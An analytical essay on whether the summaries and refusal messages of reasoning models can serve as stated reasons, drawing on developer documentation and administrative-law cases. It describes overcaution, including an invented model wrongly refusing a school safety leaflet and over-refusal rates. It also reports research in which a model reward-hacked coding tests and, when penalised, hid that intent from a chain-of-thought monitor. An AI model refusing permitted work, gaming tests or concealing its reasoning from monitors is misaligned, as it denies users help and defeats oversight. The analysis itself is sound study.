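# Hidden reasoning and shown summaries as the stated reasons for AI refusals

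## What is hidden and what is shown when a reasoning model refuses

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a request in writing before it answers. It restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the ones that fail. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Anthropic and Google now turn reasoning on by default in their newest models.

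These companies hide the text of the reasoning from users, who see at most a shorter account written by a model. For many requests this matters little, because the user can check the answer, as with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A user whose request is refused has no answer to check, only the stated reason, if there is one, and may want to dispute the refusal. This raises the questions of whether the shorter account can count as giving reasons for the refusal, and who can read the longer text behind it.

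### The texts behind one refusal

A refusal here means a response that declines all or part of a request. Up to four texts can underlie a refusal or form part of it.

The first is the developer's written rules for how its models should behave. The developer's staff write them, and the public can read the published versions, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A business that builds a product on a developer's model (a deployer) usually adds its own instructions, which its users do not normally see. The rules reach the model partly through training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reported that the company had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in context.

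The trace is the raw chain of thought that a model writes before the same model writes its answer. Neither the user nor the deployer can read the trace of the three companies' hosted models.

The summary is the shorter text that users may see instead of the trace. A model called the summarizer writes it, and this may be a different model from the one that answers. The deployer's software receives a summary if it requests one, and the user sees it only if the deployer chooses to display it.

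Last is the answer, which everyone sees.

The stated ground of a refusal is the reason the user receives, in the answer or in the summary. The operative ground is what actually led the system to refuse. In a well-run system the two should usually match, but nothing in the setup guarantees that they do.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a user asks a reasoning model, "I am writing a safety leaflet for our school. Which household cleaners must never be mixed?" The model refuses, although a good response would list the dangerous pairs, as manufacturers do on the bottles.

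The developer's written rule on the subject reads:

> Do not help anyone produce a toxic gas. Give ordinary safety information freely, and take account of any purpose the user states.

The trace, which the user never sees, contains these lines:

> The user wants to know which household cleaners must not be mixed. Some of those mixtures give off toxic gas, so a list could also serve as instructions. The rule is not to help anyone produce a toxic gas. Safety information would be fine for a protective purpose, but the user hasn't stated one, so I should decline. I'll keep the reply short and won't name any products.

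The summarizer turns this into:

> I'm looking at a question about combining household chemicals. Some combinations are dangerous, so I'm checking the request against safety guidelines. I'll decline politely and briefly.

And the answer is:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with mixing household chemicals. If you are worried about fumes, please contact your local poison centre.

The rule allowed an answer. The model mistakenly wrote in its trace that the user "has not given" a purpose, though she gave it in her opening sentence. It cited "safety guidelines" as its reason for refusing, but if the trace is accurate, it refused because it overlooked what she wrote.

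The summary is accurate, since the model did check the request against the guidelines and decide to decline, but it leaves out the only statement the user could have corrected. Had she read the trace, she could have replied that she had stated the purpose in her first sentence. With only the summary, she will probably conclude that the rules forbid the topic, and the leaflet will go out without its most useful paragraph.

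The example assumes that the trace accurately shows what led to the refusal, which real traces may not do. It also assumes that a summarizer would drop the decisive clause, but real summarizers may keep it or make other errors.

Wrongful refusals of this sort do occur. In OpenAI's tests of harmless but borderline requests, o1-preview complied with 93.0% on an internal test and 97.6% on XSTest, a public one, compared with 91.0% and 92.4% for the earlier GPT-4o. Even o1-preview therefore failed to comply with about 2% to 7% of the requests, depending on the test. These tests deliberately collect difficult cases, so wrongful refusals should be rarer in ordinary use. The figures are also two years old.

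### OpenAI's decision of September 2024

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding raw reasoning traces from users when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, it printed the model's traces for several difficult problems as a demonstration, but said it would not show raw traces to users of the product. The factors it cited included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces.

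OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and offered two partial remedies. It would train the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and for the o1 series it would show a model-generated summary. The first remedy suits a mathematics problem better than a refusal. In the cleaners case, the idea worth repeating would be the belief that the user gave no purpose, but the same trace ends with a plan to keep the answer short.

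The practice carried over to the next models. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a programming tutorial from 2025, the period of o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason for showing the reasoning only in summary. In one example, o4-mini produced 148 tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models process) when asked for a joke, and 128 of them belonged to the trace. The summary field in the response was empty because the programmer had not requested a summary.

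### What the developers return in late 2026

Most of what the companies disclose about current practice is in their documentation for programmers who use the models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. This documentation describes what the deployer can obtain, and the user can obtain no more than that.

In its current guide to reasoning models, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning tasks and confirms that it does not expose the raw reasoning. Deployers get a summary only if they request one, and for the latest models OpenAI may require them to verify their organisation first. Summary settings range from concise to detailed, and the available settings depend on the model. Deployers can always see how many tokens the reasoning used, because OpenAI bills for them.

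The sample summary in that guide, for a question about the capital of France, begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". Given this tone, a reader who did not know that a summarizer wrote it could easily mistake it for the trace itself.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the corresponding page for Claude, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. The "summarized" setting returns a summary, and "omitted" returns an empty field instead. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return the summary by default, but Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models return the empty field unless the deployer requests the summary. The main benefit Anthropic names for omitting the summary is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. Customers pay for the full trace in either case.

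Anthropic also specifies that the summary is written by a different model from the one the customer addressed. The answering model never receives the summary, so it cannot correct it, and in later turns it has no record of what the user read. Anthropic judges that summarizing preserves the key ideas of the reasoning. In the cleaners example, whether the user saw the clause about the missing purpose would depend on whether it counted as a key idea.

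A summary may also be missing because the model produced no reasoning trace. Anthropic lets its newer models decide how much to reason, and they may skip reasoning for a simple request. A one-line question about cleaning products could well be simple enough. For some requests, Anthropic may replace part of the reasoning with a block that it labels as redacted for safety. The block contains encrypted data and no readable text under any setting.

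Google follows much the same scheme. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, the interface returns only the final output by default, but a deployer can switch on what Google calls thought summaries. A summary may still be empty, for example when the model did not reason enough to produce one. Elsewhere in its documentation, Google defines thought summaries as summarized versions of the model's "raw thoughts". Google is less specific than Anthropic about which model writes the summaries. An earlier version of *Gemini thinking* states that the thinking models generate the full thoughts and then output the summaries, and it does not mention a second model.

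Google's *Thinking*, the version for Google Cloud customers, is worded more loosely. It invites users of Agent Studio, Google's console for trying out models, to inspect "the full thinking process", but later describes the same panel as showing summarized steps. The second description fits the rest of Google's documentation, and a customer who relied on the first would think the panel shows more than it does. Agent Studio displays the summaries by default, while programmers must request them. One sample summary on the page is headed "My Thought Process for Solving the Quadratic Equation" and continues for several paragraphs in a chatty first person.

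### The encrypted trace

All three companies send the customer something derived from the full trace, in encrypted form. They do this because a model that stops to use a tool, such as a web search, needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes, and some customers do not want the developer to store anything between calls. The developer's server encrypts the reasoning and attaches it to the response. The customer's software sends it back unread with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model.

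Anthropic puts the encrypted text in a field called `signature` and tells customers not to interpret or parse it. OpenAI calls its field `encrypted_content`. For customers with a no-storage agreement, OpenAI decrypts the text in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing it to disk. Google's *Thought signatures* describes an equivalent encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process, which the customer must return in later requests.

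The companies also limit where the encrypted text will work. OpenAI removes it when the customer switches to another family of models or another organisation tries to reuse it, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic ties the encrypted blocks from several of its newest models to the account that produced them or to a linked one.

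In the leaflet case, the deployer's own records may therefore contain the exact sentence in which the model went wrong, but neither the deployer nor the user can read it.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, by contrast, has its whole output, including the trace. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters so that others can run the models on their own machines. OpenAI itself has released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that these models give implementers access to the raw trace for analysis and safety research, and that the software should also keep the trace available to the model because tool use can depend on it.

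OpenAI nevertheless advises implementers not to show the trace to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal things the implementer wants to keep private, such as the rules in the model's instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, as ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API do. The summarizer there also blocks harmful content, so a reader cannot tell whether something is missing from a summary because it was unimportant or because it was blocked.

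Open weights therefore help the user only in some cases. If the school's website ran on gpt-oss and the operator followed OpenAI's advice, the leaflet writer would still see a summary. If she ran the model herself, she could open the trace and find the clause about the missing purpose. An operator could also do this for her, which is impossible with the hosted models.

| Models | Trace | Summary | What comes by default |
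|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted | Encrypted copy only | On request; OpenAI may require verification | No summary |
| Anthropic, Claude | Encrypted copy only | From a different model | No summary on Opus 4.7 and newer; a summary on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier |
| Google, Gemini API | Encrypted copy only | On request; may be empty | No summary |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Readable by whoever runs the model | Up to the implementer; OpenAI recommends one | Depends on the implementer |

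### Refusals that do not come from deliberation

In the cases discussed so far, the model itself weighed the request and declined it. Many systems also contain classifiers, separate programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. If a classifier stops a request, the reason for the refusal is in the classifier, so the answering model's trace is the wrong place to look for it.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company acknowledges that they sometimes block legitimate requests. Its *Refusals and fallback* covers the wider set of classifiers on current Claude models and describes what the deployer receives when one of them is triggered. The API returns a successful response rather than an error, with the `stop_reason`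 field set to "refusal". The `stop_details` field contains a category and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

A classifier can act before the model has produced anything. In Anthropic's published sample, the output token count is zero. Anthropic counts reasoning as output, so in that case there is no trace to summarize. A classifier can also stop the model partway through an answer. This leaves a full or partial trace, but the model may have been reasoning towards helping when the classifier stopped it.

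Anthropic lists five categories:

- `cyber`: the request could enable cyber harm, for instance by producing malware.
- `bio`: the request could enable biological harm, for instance through dangerous laboratory methods.
- `frontier_llm`: the request could help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
- `reasoning_extraction`: the request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the text of its response.
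- `general_harms`: the request falls under some other part of the usage policy.

The category and the explanation can also both be null, when a refusal fits none of these categories. Anthropic describes null as a normal and permanent value, so the interface gives no reason for some refusals. The third category is based on commercial terms. A deployer who told users that every classifier refusal was about safety would therefore misinform some of them.

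For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger a refusal. As of September 2026, it charges for refusals that come before any output in the categories where it measures few false alarms (`bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`), but not in `cyber` or `general_harms`. This suggests that false alarms are more frequent in those two categories, though Anthropic publishes no rates alongside the rule.

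The categories improve on earlier practice. An older version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, from the time of the Claude 4 models, describes a response that showed only that a refusal had occurred, and deployers had to write their own message to the user. According to Anthropic, the response now also includes the category and the sentence of explanation. Deployers still decide everything else, including whether the user sees either of them.

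If a classifier had stopped the question about cleaners, the category would probably be `general_harms`, and the explanation would be a sentence about the policy area. The user could not learn from it whether her stated purpose had played any part. Arguing with a reply like "but I told you what it was for" would not help her much either. Anthropic tells deployers to remove or rephrase the refused message, or to clear the conversation, because simply continuing, as such a reply does, will bring further refusals.

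OpenAI's interface has a comparable outcome. One of its code samples distinguishes a response that ran out of tokens from one that the content filter cut short. In the second case, the program prints only that the content filter interrupted the response.

The same request can also get a different result from another model or for another customer. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area, based on what the model can do, and offers deployers an automatic retry in which a second model answers requests the first declined. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access with fewer blocking classifiers, in three tiers. If a student and a verified professional send the same question and only the student is refused, the reason is a difference between their accounts, which can't be inferred from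 the question and may not appear in the model's trace.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A user who gets a vague refusal may ask the model what it was thinking. On several current Claude models, this can lead to a second refusal, under the category `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic's examples of triggers are a request for the reasoning verbatim or in full, a request for the model's private notes, and a form with a field for the reasoning. The triggering words can also be in the deployer's instructions, which the user cannot see. For this category, Anthropic does not suggest another model to retry with. It advises the deployer to change the prompt and to contact support if a reworded request still fails.

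Anthropic does allow requests for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the model's actions. So the leaflet writer may ask why the model declined, as long as she does not ask for the trace. The model's answer is a new text, written after the refusal.

The model is better placed to write that text if it can still see its earlier reasoning, which depends on a technical setting. According to OpenAI, its models from before GPT-5.6 do not by default see the reasoning from earlier turns when they write the next reply, while the GPT-5.6 models do. An older model therefore has to reconstruct its reasons from the visible conversation, much as an outsider would. Anthropic keeps the earlier reasoning available on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, as long as the deployer's software sends the encrypted blocks back. A model that can see its earlier reasoning could reread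 the line about the missing purpose, notice the mistake and apologise. It still would not have seen the summary, so its explanation and the summary would be separate accounts of the same refusal, and the user would have no reasoning trace to check them against.

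## The developers' case for withholding the trace

OpenAI explained its decision to hide the trace in two short paragraphs of the o1 announcement. It developed only the argument about monitoring, and mentioned user experience and competitive advantage in passing. The case for withholding the trace is stronger than those paragraphs suggest, particularly for refusals, because a model deciding whether to decline is especially likely to write something its developer would not want the public to read.

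### User experience and competition

A trace is a working document that runs long, repeats itself and includes ideas the model later drops. A hurried reader can mistake a dropped idea for the conclusion. Some traces are also hard to read, such as those OpenAI published in 2025, in which the model had begun to leave out common words such as "the" and "is", so the text looked like hasty notes. Refused users have another reason to prefer a summary, because the trace may show that the model considered whether they wanted to hurt someone before it settled on a milder view.

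People who build software on these models often still want the trace. A programmer who can read it may see that the model misunderstood an instruction or stopped working too early, and can then correct the prompt. With only a count of reasoning tokens, the programmer has to guess what went wrong. User experience is therefore a good reason to show a summary first, but it doesn't explain why a user who asks for the trace can't have it.

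Competition does explain that, since a rival could train its own model on the traces. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it hides the chain of thought both for competitive reasons and because it may include "unaligned content", such as reasoning about answers that would break the company's policies. The passage does not mention monitoring, but it is only a short definition, so the omission is weak evidence of which reason matters most to the company. The competitive reason also applies to every trace, including one as harmless as the leaflet writer's.

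### The monitoring argument

The argument for monitoring traces is that someone who reads one can learn what a model is trying to do, provided the trace is legible and faithful (it shows what actually produces the output). In 2024, OpenAI gave the example of a model that manipulates its user. The manipulation might be hard to spot in a friendly answer but easy to spot in a trace where the model plans it.

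Reading the trace can reveal a model's plan to manipulate only as long as the model has no incentive to keep the plan out of the trace. If developers penalise any trace that contains such a plan during training, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by keeping it and not writing it down, and training rewards both equally. OpenAI concluded that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought".

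If developers don't train a model to keep its trace acceptable, the trace will sometimes contain unacceptable material. The model may draft a forbidden answer before rejecting it, or consider an action the developer would never want it to take. OpenAI hid the trace because it did not want users to see such material.

The argument is that if users could see the trace, the developer would train the model to make it presentable, which would teach the model to leave things out. In the leaflet example, the model wrote that the user "hasn't stated" a purpose, which was false. A model trained to please readers might instead have written that it had carefully considered the user's circumstances. That would have hidden the mistake from OpenAI's monitors as well as from the user.

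The developer can train a summarizer to be brief, polite and safe without training the trace itself. OpenAI did train o1's trace to some extent, by teaching the model to reason there about its safety rules. This is compatible with the argument for withholding the trace, as long as the developer never penalizes the model for what the trace reveals.

### The experiment on penalised traces

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the claim about training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a reasoning model that was being trained on programming tasks and was rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. The model found ways to pass without doing the work, such as making the program exit before the tests ran or making the testing software skip them.

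The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to catch these cheats. GPT-4o caught 60% of them when it saw only the other model's actions. It caught 95% when it could also read the trace, because the other model often wrote plainly that it was going to cheat.

They then made the monitor part of the training, so that the model lost reward whenever GPT-4o flagged its trace. With a limited amount of this training, the model became both more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model still cheated at a substantial rate but learned not to write down that it intended to, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating from the trace.

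One published trace from the penalised training illustrates this. Most of the text is an apparently genuine attempt to diagnose a bug. The decision to adapt the test to fit the program's behaviour appears only near the end, in a few words that someone reading the whole trace could miss.

These cheats are simple, and the model may not need to reason in writing to carry them out, so the penalised trace could be harmless filler rather than a disguise. Either way, the trace no longer reveals the cheating to a monitor. But if it is filler, the result would be weaker evidence about tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

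The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on traces. They also suggested that developers who wanted to show users something acceptable could have a separate model summarise or clean the trace, which is essentially how hosted models work now.

The experiment supports the middle step of the monitoring argument, that training can lead a model to conceal its reasoning. However, it studied cheating on code rather than refusals, and an automatic monitor applied the penalty throughout training. User complaints might exert far less pressure, or a different kind. The experiment did not test what happens when a developer simply shows people the trace.

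### Whether showing a trace means training it

Critics noticed this gap as soon as OpenAI published the result. Showing a trace and training on readers' reactions to it are separate decisions, so a developer could keep traces free of training pressure and still show them to users, with a few exceptions for dangerous material. Some critics proposed making this the industry standard.

In early 2025, developers let users read the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some users preferred such models because they could see where the reasoning had gone wrong. A visible trace can therefore be a selling point, and customers who use it to find errors have some interest in it accurately reflecting the model's reasoning.

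The objection is logically sound. The best reply concerns how companies behave, starting with commercial pressure. Once the trace is part of the product, customers will judge it. Someone will post a screenshot of a trace that includes speculation about whether a grieving widow is lying, and a business customer will ask the developer to make sure this never happens again. The obvious way to comply is to train the model to keep such remarks out of its trace. Staff who want to protect the trace from this training would have to win the argument every time, under pressure from the sales team and from competitors with more polite traces. Most of these complaints would not arise if nobody outside the company saw the trace.

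Developers could also give in to the pressure without deciding to. Companies collect users' ratings of responses and can use them in training. If a user marks a response down after reading both the trace and the answer, the rating reflects both, and a developer who trained on it would be training on the user's reaction to the trace, perhaps without noticing. The developer could prevent this by discarding ratings from users who had opened the trace, or by collecting ratings before showing it, but would have to do so for every product and every later model.

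Developers also argue that the trace can contain harmful content, and refusals are the hardest case. To decide whether a question about chemicals is dangerous, a model may work out the dangerous answer. If the developer then showed the trace, the user would find there what the model had left out of its reply. The monitoring argument rules out penalising such passages in training. The developer could have another model remove them, but the user would then again be reading an edited text and would have to trust the editing.

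This second part of the reply justifies withholding some passages, but it is a poor reason to withhold the leaflet writer's trace, which contains no recipe or instructions. A developer could in principle release the lines that apply the rule and mark any removals. The commercial part of the reply applies more widely, because it concerns the practice of showing traces rather than the contents of any one trace. Its weight depends on how well a company could keep a promise not to train on the traces it shows, and the 2025 experiment provides no evidence about that.

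The developers' own argument also implies a drawback to their solution. If training a model to produce presentable text teaches it to leave things out, developers who train the summarizer this way should expect its summaries to omit things. These omissions would affect refused users, who see only the summary, but not the monitor, which reads the trace.

### Reasons in published rules

Users who can't read the trace have to look elsewhere for reasons, and the developers direct them to the written rules. In a passage on its consumer products in the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI committed to giving people "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", primarily through the Spec itself. It promised further transparency when it significantly adapted a model's behaviour, for instance to comply with local law, and especially where people's fundamental rights might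 be at stake.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the fuller justification, which is that people need to understand how and why an AI system is treating them as it is, and to be able to question it. A public rule helps them tell whether a surprising response is a fault or intended. OpenAI also wants people to be able to point to the relevant text when a model surprises them, and it has revised the Spec in response to public criticism.

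Publishing the rule behind a refusal is a serious alternative to showing the trace. People can learn in advance what to expect, and critics can criticize the rule before anyone receives a bad refusal. The rule also has an author that can answer for it, which generated reasoning may not. One published rule is also much easier to debate than millions of private traces.

The leaflet writer could use it to find the rule on toxic gas, which would show her that her request was allowed and that the refusal was probably a mistake. OpenAI's commitments for its consumer products include easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which would help her too. The company encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require it, so she might not be able to rely on those principles if she were using a school website instead of ChatGPT.

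### The duty to be open about a refusal

The published rules also describe how a model should behave when it declines. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update replaced the Model Spec's previous refusal style with "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can instead of just declining. OpenAI expected this to make responses near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. For a question about cleaning products, a safe completion might name the ones that shouldn't be mixed but leave out quantities and methods.

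The newest edition of the Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the guidance under five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the account of the changelog in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) mentions no new duty to explain a refusal. The blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found no change to the red-line principles, which include the commitment to transparency about rules and reasons.

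When a model declines with a vague mention of guidelines, its explanation is true but incomplete. Whether that is truthful enough depends on how much of its reason the model should volunteer. An example in the new Spec, which Infobae describes, suggests it should volunteer more. A model helping someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The example is about helping rather than refusing, but in the leaflet case the same practice would have produced a reply such as "I'm assuming you have no particular purpose in mind", which the user could have corrected in one sentence.

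It is less clear whether the duty of honesty extends to the summary. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model, not the entire product. A summarizer is a model, but it could also count as a product feature. If the answering model is honest but the summarizer omits the clause that decided the refusal, the answering model has broken no rule, yet the user is still misinformed about why the request was refused.

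Anthropic is more explicit that a refused user may not get reasons. Under the passage of the constitution quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude need not share its reasons for declining all or part of a task if it judges it prudent to withhold them, but it should be open about the fact that it is not helping. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". The constitution also rules out deliberately doing a task badly while implying that this is Claude's best effort. The January 2026 edition adds that Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Deployers cannot switch off this protection.

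Anthropic requires Claude to be open about refusing but lets it judge whether to give the reason. Some discretion is reasonable, because an exact explanation can tell a dishonest user what to change. If the model had told the leaflet writer that it refused because she gave no purpose, anyone who wanted to make toxic gas could learn to mention a school leaflet. A full explanation may also reveal a deployer's confidential instructions. But the model using this discretion may also have made the mistake, and a model that has overlooked a sentence is poorly placed to judge whether telling the user about it would be wise.

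### From the general rule to the single refusal

A refused user can learn from a published rule what the developer forbids in general, and often why, but not how the model applied the rule to her request. The leaflet writer may know the rule by heart and still not know whether the model missed her stated purpose, treated it as doubtful, or treated it as irrelevant. In the first case she could repeat the purpose, in the second she could offer evidence for it, and in the third she could argue about what the rule means.

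She also can't be sure that the rule caused the refusal. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and a deployer may narrow what the model does through instructions she can't see. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI gave deployers broad latitude, reasoning that overly restrictive products would lose in an open market. The same edition tells the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. A refusal could therefore come from a conflict between two principles, neither of which forbids the request by itself.

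The published text is incomplete as well. OpenAI leaves some internal policy distinctions out of the Spec, along with many details of how it produces the behaviour. Anthropic says it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests, and it wants Claude to put them ahead of more general forms of helpfulness. These guidelines must never conflict with the constitution, but they can determine how Claude handles a case the constitution does not cover.

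The companies differ in how far they try to settle cases in advance. Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons to Claude and let it exercise judgement, because fixed rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. It concedes that rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps them for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. This approach may well produce fewer foolish refusals, but when Claude does refuse foolishly, the published text helps the user less in working out what happened, because the refusal depended largely on a judgement about her particular request.

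A user who reads even a clear and complete rule still can't tell whether the model followed it. OpenAI aims to write the Spec up to about three months ahead of what its models do. When it tested its own models against the Spec, it reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover tone and personality as well as safety, so these are not error rates for refusals, but they do mean that a user who assumes the model obeyed the rule will sometimes be wrong. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to the text, and commits to being open about this, for example in the reports it publishes with new models. Those reports describe a model's general behaviour and would not tell a particular user that the model had refused her request in error.

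Outsiders can do some of this checking by testing the models. But *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance centre GovAI, describes significant gaps in the available evidence, partly because some violations are hard to notice. It gives the example of a user who does not realise that a model has manipulated him. A wrongful refusal can be just as hard to recognise, because a polite sentence about safety looks the same whether or not the model applied the rule correctly.

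OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation and explicit rulings. The Spec's closest equivalent to those rulings is its collection of worked examples. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model insists on an ethical justification first. Such examples show how the company wants its models to apply a principle, and the leaflet writer might find one close to her case. But a court's ruling also states the facts the judge relied on, so a party can object that the judge got them wrong. OpenAI's examples use facts chosen by its staff, while the facts the model relied on in refusing the leaflet, including the false one, are in the trace.

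## The case that a summary can be a statement of reasons

Courts and government offices explain many of their decisions in a letter or an opinion and keep the discussions, drafts and second thoughts behind those decisions private. A defender of summaries can appeal to this practice to argue that a refused user can have reasons without seeing the trace, even though the facts behind the refusal are in it. If a housing office can explain a decision without publishing its staff's deliberations, a developer should be able to explain a refusal without publishing the trace.

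This argument works only if a summary can be a statement of reasons, meaning an account of a decision that is addressed to the person it affects, that the decision-maker stands by, and that the person can challenge. An accurate description of how the decision came about is not enough, because someone who overheard the housing officers through a wall could provide one without being answerable for it.

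### Reasons as commitments

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the account of reasons that best suits this defence. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), he argued that giving a reason commits a person to a ground more general than the case at hand.

Suppose a teacher rejects an essay and says only "no". She has committed herself to nothing beyond that essay. If she says she is rejecting it because it came a day late, she has said something about late essays in general. When she accepts a late essay from someone else the following week, the first pupil can ask her what the difference is. She may have a good answer, for instance that the other pupil was ill, so the commitment is not absolute. But she owes him an answer because she gave a reason for rejecting his essay.

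The pupil can hold her to the reason she gave without knowing what went through her mind. She may have hesitated for an hour, or suspected him of copying and then dropped the idea. Similarly, a summary could leave out most of a trace and still state a reason, provided that someone agrees to be held to it.

Commitment to a stated reason is not enough, though. A teacher who disliked the pupil could say she rejected his essay because it was late, apply that rule to every late essay from then on, and still have misled him about her real reason. Legal systems that require reasons therefore have further requirements.

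### Private deliberation and public grounds

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that litigants should not have been allowed to question an official about how he had reached his decision. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for the agencies that served the Kansas City stockyards, and the agencies sued. A lower court let them question him at length about how he had studied the record, which ran to thousands of pages, and about his talks with subordinates. The agencies stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in their favour by one of his own officials.

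Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, held that the questioning should never have taken place. Examining a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and he thought that an official who decides cases much as a judge does deserves the same protection. In his view, the agencies were not entitled to ask why the official had disregarded the memorandum. That memorandum is the closest thing in the case to a line in a trace, since it contained an argument that the official had before him but did not find persuasive.

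They still had the Secretary's elaborate written findings, and Justice Owen Roberts used them against him in dissent. Conditions in the trade had changed after 1933, yet the new cost findings matched the old ones to the fourth decimal place, with one immaterial exception. Roberts concluded that the Secretary had not considered the changes at all. The majority thought he had, but Roberts could make his case from a document everyone had, without questioning the Secretary.

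Two years later the Court decided how far such documents bind the officials who issue them. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the managers of a company under reorganisation had bought some of its preferred shares. The Commission, which regulates American securities markets, refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other shareholders could. It claimed to be applying a rule the courts had already established for people in positions of trust, and did not accuse the managers of fraud.

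The Court found that the courts had laid down no such rule. The Commission's lawyers then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the order anyway. Frankfurter answered that the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order, and that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". He also required agencies to disclose their grounds clearly, because a court cannot review a decision without knowing them, though he did not ask for "artistic refinement".

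Justice Hugo Black complained in dissent that the majority was only making the Commission use more words, and he had a point. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result with a new explanation, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Murphy.

An official who publishes no grounds has weaker protection. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) dealt with a plan for a six-lane highway through a city park in Memphis. Congress had forbidden the Secretary of Transportation to fund such a road if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary approved it without saying why he thought there was none. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit to show that he had made the decision himself and that it was sound.

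Marshall dismissed these statements as after-the-fact rationalisations. He sent the case back for a review of everything the Secretary had before him, and allowed the lower court to call the officials to explain the decision if necessary. Where officials publish findings together with the decision, as in *Morgan*, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the court can question them. The Secretary could also write findings now, but the lower court would have to read them critically.

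English courts have reached much the same bargain. The UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) explains that judges reviewing public decisions rarely hear oral evidence, so they generally accept the authority's version of the facts. In exchange, they hold the authority to the formal record of its decision, because a later account may be only what somebody wishes the record had contained.

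The leading English case is *Regina v Westminster City Council ex parte Ermakov*, which the Court of Appeal decided in November 1995 (reported in 1996). A man who had moved from Greece applied to the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his story, received no reply and turned him down. An officer later said in a sworn statement that the true reasons differed from those in the decision letter, and that the man had accommodation available in Greece. The court did not allow the council to change its reasons.

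This rule is somewhat flexible. In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art & Design* (2001), a student complained that her second-year grades took no proper account of extenuating circumstances. The college rejected her complaint without giving reasons, then supplied them in a later letter. The judge in the High Court of England and Wales accepted the late reasons, though "not without considerable hesitation", according to the New Law Journal. The Estates Gazette reports a later appeal over a planning permission that raised the same issue. The judges held that a court may admit later evidence that clarifies, corrects or adds to the original reasons, but should not generally admit evidence that directly conflicts with the record.

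### Who is held to stated grounds

American law does not bind every decision-maker in this way. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, contrasts agencies with Congress and the lower courts. The Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court may affirm a judgment that reached the right result for the wrong reasons. Frankfurter explained in *Chenery* that an appeal court would waste time by sending a case back when it could supply the correct ground itself, but that it cannot supply a judgement that Congress entrusted to the agency alone.

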